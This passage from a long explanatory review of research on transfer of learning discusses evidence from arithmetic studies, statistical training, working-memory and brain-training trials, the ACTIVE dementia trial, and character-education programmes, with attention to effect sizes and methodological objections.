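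Banerjee and colleagues' claim of "no transfer in either direction" is too strong. They tested addition and multiplication using the same numbers with and without a concrete context. Working children got 72% right with a context and 64% without, and pupils got 73% and 78%. These differences are far smaller than the gap between nearly perfect sales and 15% on written division. The larger gap involves a change of task as well as setting, because a sale doesn't require long division. The pupils answered 96% of imaginary sales correctly when they had paper and time, so their trouble with the shopping problem may come largely from having to do it in their heads.

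Subtraction is better evidence for a failure of transfer. Giving change requires it, yet about half the working children failed the written subtractions. Among the working children, those still in school did almost twice as well on problems without a context as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem. Families had chosen which children went to school and which worked, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

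Nervousness and laziness did not explain the children's failure either. Encouragement and an easier start lowered the working children's reported stress but did not improve their subtraction. Small rewards made no clear difference to the pupils. Hints had helped people with the tumour problem, but they did not help here. When researchers suggested rounding the numbers or imagining a familiar setting, the working children's scores moved by two percentage points at most. A hint can remind people of a method they already have in a usable form, but these children apparently didn't have one for problems of this kind.

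### Teaching a statistical rule

Teaching the general rule can work better. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a large random sample usually reflects the whole population better than a small one. Some people read four pages about estimating the proportion of red and blue gumballs in an urn. Others saw the law applied to three everyday problems, all about things people can measure objectively, as in sport.

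Everyone then answered open questions about everyday situations. In one question, an old man warns Keith that one of two slot machines is fixed. Keith plays both for a couple of minutes a day, wins on that machine, and concludes that the old man is wrong. A good answer is that the old man has a much larger sample because he has played for years.

Both kinds of training made such answers more common and better. People who had seen only examples about measurable things improved just as much on questions about chance devices and personal impressions, such as which college to choose. Judged by subject matter, this looks like far transfer. It is less surprising on the rule account, because people had learned a very general rule, which was to check how big a sample is whenever someone draws a conclusion from it.

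According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, laboratory sessions of under an hour can teach such principles. Longer training also seems to help. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett report large effects of graduate study in psychology and medicine, and argue that psychologists had rejected formal discipline on rather weak evidence. But the students chose their own subjects, and those who chose psychology may already have been more ready to learn statistics. The results support teaching widely applicable rules, a much narrower claim than the idea that Latin strengthens the mind.

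### Detterman's objection

In a 1993 chapter, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that experiments like these succeed because the researcher points people to the similarity, which is closer to instructing them than to observing transfer. His advice, quoted in Econlib's *More golden advice from Douglas Detterman* (2011), was "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them".

The details of the experiments give him a good deal of support, because some participants got hints that few people get when making a real decision, such as choosing a college. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, all ten students with the fortress story solved the tumour problem, but three did so only after the experimenter reminded them of the story. Fong and colleagues told the trained groups, just before the test, that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems.

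But some people transfer a method without a hint. Of the students who had memorised only the fortress story, 41% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with about one in ten people who had no story. Fong and colleagues also found that statistics training helped people in an experiment that tested them completely outside the training setting. And a hint only helps people who have already learned something it can remind them of. This suggests that people often learn methods they could use elsewhere, but then fail to think of them.

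Detterman's rule is sound advice for teachers whenever they know what their pupils will need. An Econlib reader pointed out that one can directly teach existing economic theories, but not how to think up new ones.

### Faster learning later

In *Rethinking Transfer*, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz object to the tests rather than the training. They argue that researchers usually ask people to solve a new problem at the first attempt, without books, colleagues or feedback. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up and try again, so earlier learning may show in how quickly they master the new subject. *Learning By Doing* (2016) describes an alternative test that gives people something to study, such as a worked example, between the original lesson and the final problem.

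Suppose trained and untrained pupils both score 40% on a new kind of problem. After the same short lesson, the trained pupils score 70% and the others 55%. An ordinary transfer test, like those of Thorndike and Woodworth, would have measured only the scores before the lesson and missed the 15-point difference. The text-editor studies could detect this kind of benefit because they measured how long people took to learn a second editor. They found that experience with the first editor greatly reduced that time. But the editors had a lot in common, so the studies don't show that training speeds up learning in general.

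### Comparing examples

Teachers can also make people more likely to notice a likeness without a hint. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had some people read two stories with the same solution before they saw the tumour problem. For example, a story about soldiers converging on a fortress and one about firefighters aiming many small hoses at a blaze share the idea of weak forces meeting at one point. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people who better described what two stories shared were more likely to solve the new problem. That link could partly reflect ability, since clever people may do both well.

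Experiments that vary whether or how people compare cases avoid this problem. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation to beginners. Those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied two cases one at a time, and more help with the comparison raised the rate of transfer further. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this sort of transfer. Even so, in another experiment, only about half of the people who compared three similar problems solved a fourth.

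Comparison and reminders help people who know a usable method but don't think of it. They probably do little for a child who subtracts correctly when selling onions but cannot do the same subtraction on paper. That child needs practice in turning one form of the problem into the other.

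## Does brain training improve anything beyond the trained tasks?

Brain training aims to enlarge a basic mental capacity so that every task that depends on it becomes easier, whereas someone who learns the law of large numbers learns a rule. Most of the research concerns working memory. A person who adds 47 and 38 mentally has to keep 15 in mind while adding the tens, and a reader has to remember how a long sentence began. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* that arithmetic, geometry and reading comprehension all need working memory.

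People with more working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In these tests, people often see a grid of patterns with one piece missing and choose the piece that completes it. According to *Enhancing Intelligence*, working memory and fluid reasoning are both limited by how many items, and how many relations between them, people can keep in mind at once. If training raises those limits, reasoning should improve too, even though the reasoning test looks nothing like the training.

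The claim that training working memory improves other abilities sounds like formal discipline, but it is also compatible with the identical elements theory if working memory itself is the shared element. It is doubtful, though, that practice enlarges working memory at all. Steve Faloon practised recalling digits for two years and still remembered only about seven letters. The correlation between working memory and intelligence also doesn't show that raising one would raise the other.

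### The dual n-back task

In an n-back task, a person follows a sequence and responds whenever the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are T, K, T, M, R, M, the person should respond at the second T and the second M. In the dual version, they hear letters while watching a square jump around a screen, and have to track both sequences. The program adjusts *n* to the person's performance, as *How to build better memory training games* describes, so the task stays hard.

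Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that working memory training raised fluid intelligence. Four groups trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and people who trained for longer gained more. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the training explained 7% of the variance in intelligence scores. If the trained and untrained groups were the same size, their gains would differ by roughly half a standard deviation.

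However, the control groups were passive, so expectation may account for some of the gain. The larger gain with more training doesn't rule this out, because 19 days of effort may also raise expectations more than 8 days.

Thomas Redick and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2013 and found no gain in intelligence. Sala and colleagues cite this experiment as one of several in which large early effects shrank or disappeared. Another team gave young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back and a matched group 20 sessions of tracking moving objects (*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*). Both groups became much better at their own task and kept the improvement for at least six months. Neither did better than an untrained group on any other test, including other tests of working memory.

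Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, likewise found no transfer among 57 people aged 30 to 60 after five weeks of training. A trial of that size could easily miss a benefit of a quarter of a standard deviation, so none of these null results rules out a small effect.

### Trials with the general public

The neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 2010 with viewers of a British science television programme. The Hospitalist reports that 4,678 people practised six tasks involving reasoning and planning, and 4,014 practised six tasks involving memory, attention and mathematics. A control group of 2,738 looked up answers to questions online. After six weeks, the trained people improved at their tasks, but all three groups improved by only 0.01 to 0.22 standard deviations on the untrained tests. The controls improved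 slightly more than the trained groups on two measures, and people who did more sessions did not gain more.

With groups this large, chance typically shifts the difference between them by only about 0.025 standard deviations, so a benefit of 0.1 would have been obvious. Dropout is a bigger worry. The groups started at about the same size, so the control group lost far more people. If mainly the less motivated controls left, those who remained would have tended to score higher, which could hide a benefit of training.

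*No gain from brain training* (Katsnelson, 2010) reports another objection, from the neurologist Peter Snyder. Owen's participants were about 40 on average, whereas most commercial programs are meant for people over 60. Older people start with lower and more varied scores, so they may have more to gain. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) describes a trial that partly answers this objection. The researchers assigned 103 healthy older adults to three months with a brain-training app or to an active control. The app users improved at every trained task but did no better than the controls on tests of working memory, speed, attention or language.

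People who choose to do brain training don't seem to be sharper either. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) compared users with non-users in surveys of 60,222 people and found that users had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people may take up brain training when they notice their memory getting worse.

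### Correcting the averages

Sala and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. For working memory training, they used other memory tests to measure near transfer, and tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and speed to measure far transfer. The table shows the average effects (g) before and after two corrections.

| Working memory training | Near transfer | Far transfer |
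|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Active controls only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Corrected for publication bias only | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Both corrections | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The first correction drops every comparison with a passive control group, which leaves 62 of 99 samples for near transfer and 70 of 119 for far transfer. The average falls by 0.06 for near transfer and 0.09 for far transfer. Similar drops make sense if expectation and attention raise scores a little on any test. The drop removes a fifth of the near transfer but three-quarters of the far transfer, which was much smaller to begin with.

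To account for publication bias, they mostly relied on the relation between a trial's result and its precision. Publication bias inflates the results of small trials most, and small trials have large standard errors, which measure how far chance moves a result. Suppose published trials with a standard error of 0.30 have an average effect of 0.35, and those with a standard error of 0.10 have an average effect of 0.15. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.05 where the standard error is zero, so 0.05 is the estimated effect for an infinitely large trial.

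A second version of the method uses the square of the standard error instead. With the same invented trials it gives

slope = (0.35 − 0.15) ÷ (0.09 − 0.01) = 2.5

estimate = 0.15 − 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.125

The two versions can therefore give quite different estimates. Sala and colleagues generally used the second when the first showed signs of a real effect, and otherwise chose whichever estimate was closest to zero. This rule pushes the far-transfer figures towards zero, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Small trials might also have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer supervision. But the rule hardly affects the conclusion, because the average far transfer with active controls was only 0.03 before any correction for publication bias. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from −0.02 to 0.07.

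Sala and colleagues also checked whether some groups benefited more than others. Before the corrections, near transfer averaged 0.45 for typically developing children, 0.55 for children with learning disabilities, 0.20 for adults and 0.29 for older adults. Chance explains only about a quarter of this variation. Far transfer in the same groups averaged 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13, a smaller spread than chance alone would normally produce.

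### Capacity or technique?

A gain on other memory tests could mean that working memory has grown, or that people have learned tricks that work on memory tests in general, much as Faloon's running times helped him with other digit tasks. Sala and colleagues favour the second explanation, because a larger working memory should have improved reasoning and schoolwork too.

The strength of this argument depends on how much far transfer the shared-resource theory predicts. Suppose working memory and reasoning correlate at 0.5, entirely because working memory limits reasoning. Raising working memory by 0.2 standard deviations should then raise reasoning by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is hard to detect.

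Typically developing children provide a better test than adults because their memory scores rose much more. In trials with active controls, they gained 0.43 on memory tests, so the theory predicts a gain of about 0.21 elsewhere. The actual gain was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.14, which counts fairly strongly against the theory. Adults gained 0.15 on memory tests, which predicts about 0.08 elsewhere. Their actual gain was 0.09 before correction for publication bias and −0.01 after it, so their results are compatible with a small real effect.

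Sala and colleagues used only tests given immediately after the training, because few trials had tested people later. This is an important gap because a better working memory may help children mainly by letting them learn more from each lesson, and that benefit would take months to appear.

### Music, chess and video games

The same analysis covers activities that might exercise the mind more broadly than a memory task. The table shows their average far-transfer effects. Exergames are video games that combine mental tasks with physical exercise.

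| Programme | All trials | Active controls only | Samples with active controls | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | 18 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | 25 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | 4 | −0.03 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 | 8 | −0.02 |

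Music training had the largest effect before the corrections and practically none after them, though Bigand and Tillmann's objection to some of the active control groups applies here too. Action games are the only case where active controls did not reduce the average effect, so the result there depends on the correction for publication bias, which is harder to trust. Sala and colleagues rejected both versions of the regression because they gave negative estimates, as low as −0.43, and instead used a method that fills in trials presumed to be missing.

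The chess estimate is based on only three samples, and its confidence interval, −0.15 to 0.25, includes a benefit that a school might well want. Sala and colleagues' claim that the lack of far transfer is an invariant of human cognition is stronger than data like these support. They acknowledge that, strictly, their findings apply only to the programmes and populations they examined. They left out commercial brain-training programmes because they found no suitable meta-analysis.

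### The case for optimism

Many researchers who develop cognitive training think averages like these are the wrong thing to measure. In 2019, Green and 47 colleagues argued that different kinds of training will produce different patterns of effects. On this view, pooling chess with memory drills is like averaging the effects of all pills. A null average would show that most of the pills don't work, but one of them might.

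Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that this is a hypothesis and that the data count against it. They describe a teaching example by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which presents 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer generated all 30 results from a single true correlation of 0.33, with about 40 people per study. The resulting correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of them are significant. Readers soon find patterns that are entirely due to chance, such as a link that seems stronger among young workers and in large organisations.

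Gobet and Sala think researchers have been wrong to invent reasons why one cognitive training programme succeeded and another failed. They propose testing first whether results vary by more than chance, and looking for explanations only if they do. For far transfer, they find almost no such variation once they account for the type of control group.

The average effect of 0.03 is a good reason not to rely on successful trials picked out afterwards, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that a few programmes work. The average would be the same if one programme in ten had an effect of 0.3 and the rest had none. The test for variation is only moderate evidence against this, because most of the trials are small and their results vary widely by chance. A programme with an unusual design and a large trial deserves to be judged separately.

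### Working memory lessons in German schools

Berger and colleagues ran such a trial with 572 children aged six and seven in Mainz, Germany. They randomly assigned 15 first-grade classes to working memory training and 16 to ordinary lessons. The trained children spent about half an hour a day for 25 school days on Cogmed, a commercial program, in place of lessons that were mostly in mathematics or German. Eight of its ten tasks involved remembering positions and shapes. The researchers tested the children about a month after the training, after six months, and after a year or slightly more.

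| Test | About 1 month | 6 months | 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Fluid intelligence | Not significant | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Resisting impulses | Not significant | Not significant | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

On an untrained test of memory for positions, the trained children scored 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations higher at all three time points. In the test of resisting impulses, children pressed a button quickly for most symbols but had to hold back for one. Reading also appeared to improve after a year, but this result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Training did not affect how long children could sustain attention.

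Three years later, parents of 393 of the children reported which kind of secondary school their child would attend. The trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track, the usual route to university in Germany. For comparison, the gap between children whose mothers had a degree and other children in the control group was 32 points.

Berger and colleagues suggest the delay arose because early skills make later learning easier. A child who can keep more in mind gets a little more from each geometry lesson, and the advantage builds up. If so, trials that test people just after training would miss most of the benefit. The training also emphasised shapes and positions, which fits the finding that geometry improved but arithmetic did not. A placebo effect would probably be strongest at first and wouldn't favour geometry.

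The size of the effects is harder to explain. Memory for positions rose by a little over 0.4 standard deviations and geometry by almost as much. If better memory alone caused the gain in geometry, geometry would have to depend almost entirely on this kind of memory. The researchers estimate that changes in working memory account for between half and two-thirds of the gains in geometry, reading and fluid intelligence, so something else must have contributed, perhaps something that affected whole classes. German primary pupils usually keep the same classmates and teacher for four years, and the teachers knew which classes had trained. A teacher who believed that the training had worked might have treated the children differently, or encouraged more of them to apply for the academic track. The researchers acknowledge that the training may have changed teachers' attitudes.

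Because there were only 31 classes, chance also matters more than one would expect from the number of children. After correcting for the small number of classes, the confidence interval for the school-track result runs from roughly 2 to 29 percentage points. The gain in fluid intelligence is no longer significant under the strictest of the researchers' corrections for multiple tests, though the main results in geometry and resisting impulses hold up better.

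The Mainz trial is still the best evidence that working memory training can transfer far. It was large, lost few children in the first year, and waited longer after training to test them than almost any other trial. But Gobet and Sala report that meta-analyses of working memory training, including a separate one of Cogmed, show almost no far transfer when the comparison is with active controls. Another team should repeat the Mainz trial, with the same delay before testing, before schools give up 25 lessons for the training.

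### Dementia and the ACTIVE trial

*A digital intervention to protect cognitive health in older adults* (Little, Essery and colleagues, 2026) tested a website with 11,563 British adults aged 60 to 85 who had low scores on a reasoning test. The website offered up to 12 brain-training games along with advice on exercise and a Mediterranean diet, and one group also received short telephone or email support. After a year, people given the website alone scored 0.5 points higher on reasoning (about 0.08 standard deviations) than controls who received a page of advice, and those who also had support scored 0.97 points higher than controls (about 0.15 standard deviations).

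Nobody can tell how much of this came from the games, because everyone with the website had the whole package. The controls also improved, by 3.2 points, far more than the website added. Little and colleagues suggest that testing and simple advice probably help, but people chosen for a low score usually do better the next time anyway, because some of them were just having a bad day when first tested.

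The most striking claim about dementia comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to an untrained control group. Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. The researchers then randomly selected about half of those who had completed at least eight sessions to receive up to four booster sessions at 11 months and up to four more at 35 months.

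NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed task. An object flashes in the centre of a screen, and the person says which of two objects it was. The flashes get shorter as the person improves. Later the person must also spot a second object that appears in varying positions near the edge of the screen.

People improved at what they had practised. Coe, Miller and colleagues report in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* that 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved just after training. The speed and reasoning groups kept an advantage for ten years in the area they had trained in. But in 2019, Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of whom were researchers on the trial, wrote in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* that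 such training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday life.

In February 2026, Coe and colleagues reported how many participants were diagnosed with dementia within 20 years. They used the insurance records of 2,021 people in Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rates of new diagnoses at any given time among people who are alive and not yet diagnosed. A ratio of 0.75 means the rate is a quarter lower than among the controls.

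| Group | Diagnosed | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| Memory training | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed training, whole group | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

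Only the speed group with boosters differs significantly from the controls. In *Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk*, Pease (2026) reports that the researchers consider this one of the first large randomised trials to show that any intervention can lower the incidence of dementia.

### Objections to the dementia result

Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, disagrees. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, he says that the only valid randomised comparisons are between each of the three whole training groups and the controls, and none of these is significant. The booster groups include only people who completed at least eight sessions, while the control group includes everyone. People who missed sessions may have been in worse health, so leaving them out could make the training look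 more effective than it was.

The figures suggest that this bias exists but is small. Of the 47 people in the speed group who missed too many sessions, 26 (55%) later received a diagnosis. Excluding these 47 people lowers the group's rate only from 43.6% to 42.4%, which explains little of the gap between 40% and 49%.

Leurent's objection about multiple comparisons is more serious. Coe and colleagues compared six subgroups with the controls and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. If the training did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The true figure is somewhat lower because the comparisons share a control group. The confidence interval for speed training with boosters implies a p-value of about 0.018. Multiplying this by six, the simplest correction, gives about 0.11, which is not significant.

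Leurent also says that the researchers did not specify this analysis in advance. Their registered plan did not mention the boosters. They call this an oversight and point out that boosters were part of the trial's design from the beginning. Earlier publications confirm this, so the researchers did not invent the subgroups after seeing the results. But because the plan omitted the boosters, it does not show that the researchers always intended this to be the main comparison.

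Coe and colleagues also report a better comparison, which avoids the problem of missed sessions. Among people who had completed the speed training, they compared those randomly assigned to boosters with those randomly assigned to none. The hazard ratio was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, which is on the edge of significance. The same comparison gave 0.95 for memory training and 0.91 for reasoning training, and neither was significant.

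Other evidence supports their view. Doctors made the diagnoses independently of the trial, and the records cover people who had stopped taking part. An earlier analysis, using the trial's own tests, found a hazard ratio of 0.71 for speed training after ten years. But *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives the interval as 0.50 to 0.998, which nearly includes 1, or no effect. The two results are also not independent, because they come from the same group of people. Speed training was also associated with fewer at-fault car crashes six years later. This is a more plausible kind of transfer, since drivers have to notice things at the edge of their view.

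The explanation for the dementia result is more speculative. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years Later* (2026) gives two suggestions from the researchers. The speed program adapted to each person's level, unlike the other two courses, and it built an unconscious habit, while the others taught explicit strategies. But if these differences explained the result, the whole speed group should have done better than the other trained groups, and the three hazard ratios are almost identical. The differences also don't explain why people who completed the speed course without boosters did no better than the controls. Coe and colleagues suggest that more training may work better, or that the boosters strengthened the training by adapting to people's improved abilities. If the training had a modest effect or none, chance differences between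 the people with and without boosters could produce the same pattern.

Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK notes in the Science Media Centre comments that diagnoses from health records cannot show whether the training changed the underlying diseases. Karlene Ball, one of the trial's researchers, owns stock in the company that sells the speed program, which is a reason to want confirmation from an independent team.

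On balance, the result is a good reason to test speed training again, but not to recommend it for preventing dementia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a larger trial, PACT, has enrolled about 7,500 people aged 65 and over. Each participant is asked to complete 45 sessions over several years, more than twice the maximum in ACTIVE.

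## What do character education programmes change?

Some character education consists of a set of lessons for one class, or a single event such as a talk by an inspirational speaker. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, calls such programmes modular. Teachers, parents and pupils help plan a comprehensive programme, which combines lessons with other methods, such as adults setting an example, special events and community service.

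*Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010) describes Love in a Big World, a Nashville-based programme. Over 30 weeks, teachers lead reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty, responsibility and self-control, and the school adds assemblies and service projects. Positive Action is a more extensive programme that a teacher named Carol Gerber Allred began developing in 1977. According to *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects*, teachers give 15-minute lessons on up to four days a week, while the principal and a committee organise school-wide activities to encourage good behaviour. Counsellors can give extra lessons to high-risk pupils, and parents can teach matching ones at home.

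### From the lesson to conduct elsewhere

Suppose a girl has discussed in class whether a boy in a story should own up to breaking a window. A week later, a shopkeeper gives her too much change. For the lesson to affect what she does, she has to see that the two situations are similar, remember what she concluded in class, and care about it more than about the money. Many of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to notice that the fortress story could help with the tumour problem, but those who did notice had no reason not to use it, whereas the girl would have to give up money to act on what she learned.

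According to Positive Action, children feel good about themselves when they do something good, and that feeling leads to more good thoughts and actions. If this is right, good conduct could spread to situations that look nothing like the lesson. The identical elements theory predicts much less spread, unless pupils learn a very general habit, such as asking whether they would mind other people knowing what they did.

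### The average effect

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies with 307,512 participants. The average effect was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28). There were signs of publication bias, and correcting for it lowered the average effect, but the effect remained positive and statistically significant.

Single sessions had larger effects than usual, the opposite of what one would expect if lessons build character gradually. There were few studies of single sessions, so a few lucky results could explain this. Researchers can also test pupils straight after a single session on exactly what it covered, whereas a test at the end of a three-year programme measures only what has lasted. And short studies are cheap to run and easy to abandon if they find no effect, so the published ones may overstate the benefit.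 Any of these could produce the pattern even if an hour of character education does less good than a year of it. Mentoring, which relies more on a relationship with an adult than on lessons, also had larger effects.

Three programmes did better than average in several studies, including moral dilemma discussion, in which pupils argue about what someone should do in a hard case. The method is based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. ASCD's *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, an older review, notes that research on this method had measured only one outcome, the stage of moral reasoning that pupils reached. Pupils who have practised arguing about dilemmas then argue about them in a more advanced way, which is near transfer. The review reports weaker results for values clarification, a popular method of the period in which pupils examine their own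 values. Researchers had measured many outcomes of it, but seldom found the predicted change in more than 20% of studies.

Earlier reviews were more favourable. The What Works in Character Education project covered research from 1945 to 2004, and a reanalysis of 64 of its studies, with 96,930 participants, found an average effect of 0.33. The effects varied a lot between studies, and the confidence interval, 0.21 to 0.45, overlaps with the one in Brown and colleagues' 2023 analysis. Marvin Berkowitz and Melinda Bier ran the original project and also worked on the 2023 analysis, which probably includes many of the same studies, so the two averages are not independent evidence.

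In *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship Between Character Education and Student Achievement*, education researcher William Jeynes pooled 52 studies covering more than 225,000 students. He found that character education was associated with higher achievement on every type of measure, and with more integrity, compassion and self-discipline. The effects were largest in high school, which Jeynes, quoted by Religion News Service, contrasts with the usual emphasis on starting young. But these are associations, and a school with the time and staff to teach character may be better run in other ways, so its pupils might have done well without the lessons.

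### Seven programmes in 84 schools

The US government paid for a trial that avoids this problem. The research company Mathematica randomly assigned 84 schools in six states either to adopt one of seven programmes, such as Love in a Big World or Positive Action, or to carry on as usual. According to NYSSBA's *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010), the programmes had shown earlier signs of success or had a history of use in schools. Each programme had its own site, with 12 to 18 schools, according to the Institute of Education Sciences.

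The study included 6,660 pupils, according to the agency's announcement, which The Falcon Project (2012) reposted. The evaluators followed them from the start of third grade in 2004 to the end of fifth grade in 2007. Each year they measured 20 outcomes covering social and emotional development, behaviour, schoolwork and the atmosphere of the school. The children, their caregivers, teachers and principals provided the information.

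The programmes increased character teaching. In schools with a programme, 68% to 72% of teachers reported using an activity aimed at a character goal, compared with 20% to 36% in control schools. But the Social and Character Development Research Consortium's *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010) reports no differences between the two groups of pupils in social and emotional competence, behaviour, academic performance or views of the school.

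Ruby and Doolittle (2010) give the number of statistically significant results in each analysis. At the usual threshold, about one estimate in 20 will be significant by chance even if a programme does nothing.

| Analysis | Estimates | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes together, year by year | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Each programme, year by year | 420 | 16 (9 good, 7 bad) | 21 |
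| Each programme, growth over three years | 126 | 6 (2 good, 4 bad) | 6 |
| By gender, year by year | 54 | 8 | 3 |
| By pupils' initial risk, year by year | 270 | 41 | 14 |

The results in the first three rows are close to what we would expect if the programmes had no effect. Results from a single year can be misleading. After one year of Love in a Big World, pupils were more altruistic and more supportive of their teachers. By the third year these gains had gone, and the pupils felt less safe and were less engaged with learning than those in the control schools.

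The trial is strong evidence against the claim that typical programmes have an effect as large as the published average, but weak evidence about any one programme. Suppose that 4% of the variation in pupils' scores is between schools rather than within them. With 84 schools, chance would typically shift the difference between the two groups by about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.07 if 10% of the variation were between schools. In either case, a true effect of 0.24 across the seven programmes would almost certainly have shown up. For a single programme with 12 schools, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.13, and the evaluators would miss an effect of 0.24 more often than not.

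Mark Greenberg, who studied one of the other programmes, objected that most pupils already behave well. If 80% have no behaviour problems, a programme can visibly improve only the remaining 20%. Improving their conduct by half a standard deviation would raise the school average by only 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily go undetected even in a trial of this size. Allen Ruby, one of the report's authors, replied that the local research teams had agreed to the design in advance and had expected the programmes to help everyone.

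The evaluators also looked separately at pupils with different levels of initial risk, and the table shows about three times as many significant results there as chance would produce. The programmes may have helped some children and harmed others. But the extra results may be weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a child who does badly on one measure tends to do badly on several, so chance results come in clusters. Ruby and Doolittle concluded that the programmes had not improved outcomes for any specific subgroup.

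The control schools ran character activities of their own, so the trial compared more character education with less. It does not show what would happen if schools stopped teaching character altogether.

### Positive Action

Positive Action has the best-known favourable results, mostly from two randomised trials led by Brian Flay of Oregon State University, who is married to the programme's founder. In Hawaii, Flay's team reported better behaviour and schoolwork. In 2007, the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that rates education research, gave a progress report on this trial its highest rating. The trial no longer has that official approval, which advocates once cited, because in 2023 the Clearinghouse decided that a later report on it did not meet its standards. The later report had not shown that the two groups of schools in the analysis were equivalent. The lower rating does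 not mean that the original findings were wrong, because the Clearinghouse was rating a different report and has updated its standards over the years.

For the second trial, in Chicago, Flay's team selected seven pairs of similar schools with many poor pupils and assigned one school in each pair to Positive Action. Pupils in those schools reported 31% fewer kinds of substance use, 37% fewer violent behaviours and 41% fewer bullying behaviours than pupils in the control schools. They also reported 27% less disruptive behaviour, but that difference was not statistically significant.

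Bavarian, Lewis and colleagues (2013) concluded that the programme also influenced academic outcomes in Chicago. The What Works Clearinghouse reviewed their paper, *Using Social-Emotional and Character Development to Improve Academic Outcomes*, in 2018. It gave the trial its highest rating for design but found none of the academic effects significant.

| Outcome in Chicago | Positive Action | Control | Significant? |
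|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 5.58 | 6.95 | No |
| State reading test | 2.72 | 2.64 | No |
| State mathematics test | 2.79 | 2.67 | No |

All three differences favour Positive Action, and absence was about a fifth lower in the schools that used it. With only 14 schools, a real benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so these results are better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the programme failed.

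The Chicago trial was also a site of the federal evaluation, which the Institute of Education Sciences later extended to eighth grade. So Flay's team reported clear benefits from the programme at a site where the federal evaluators found no consistent ones. After adjusting for differences between the groups, researchers at another of the seven sites also reported small improvements (0.20 to 0.30) in concentration, prosocial behaviour and aggression.

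Several things could explain the disagreement. The local researchers knew their programmes well and could choose measures that suited them. Flay also argues that effects take time to appear in poor neighbourhoods. His argument is plausible for drug use, because few eight-year-olds use drugs and a benefit can't appear until some of their peers start. For most other outcomes, though, the effects of school social programmes tend to weaken after the lessons end.

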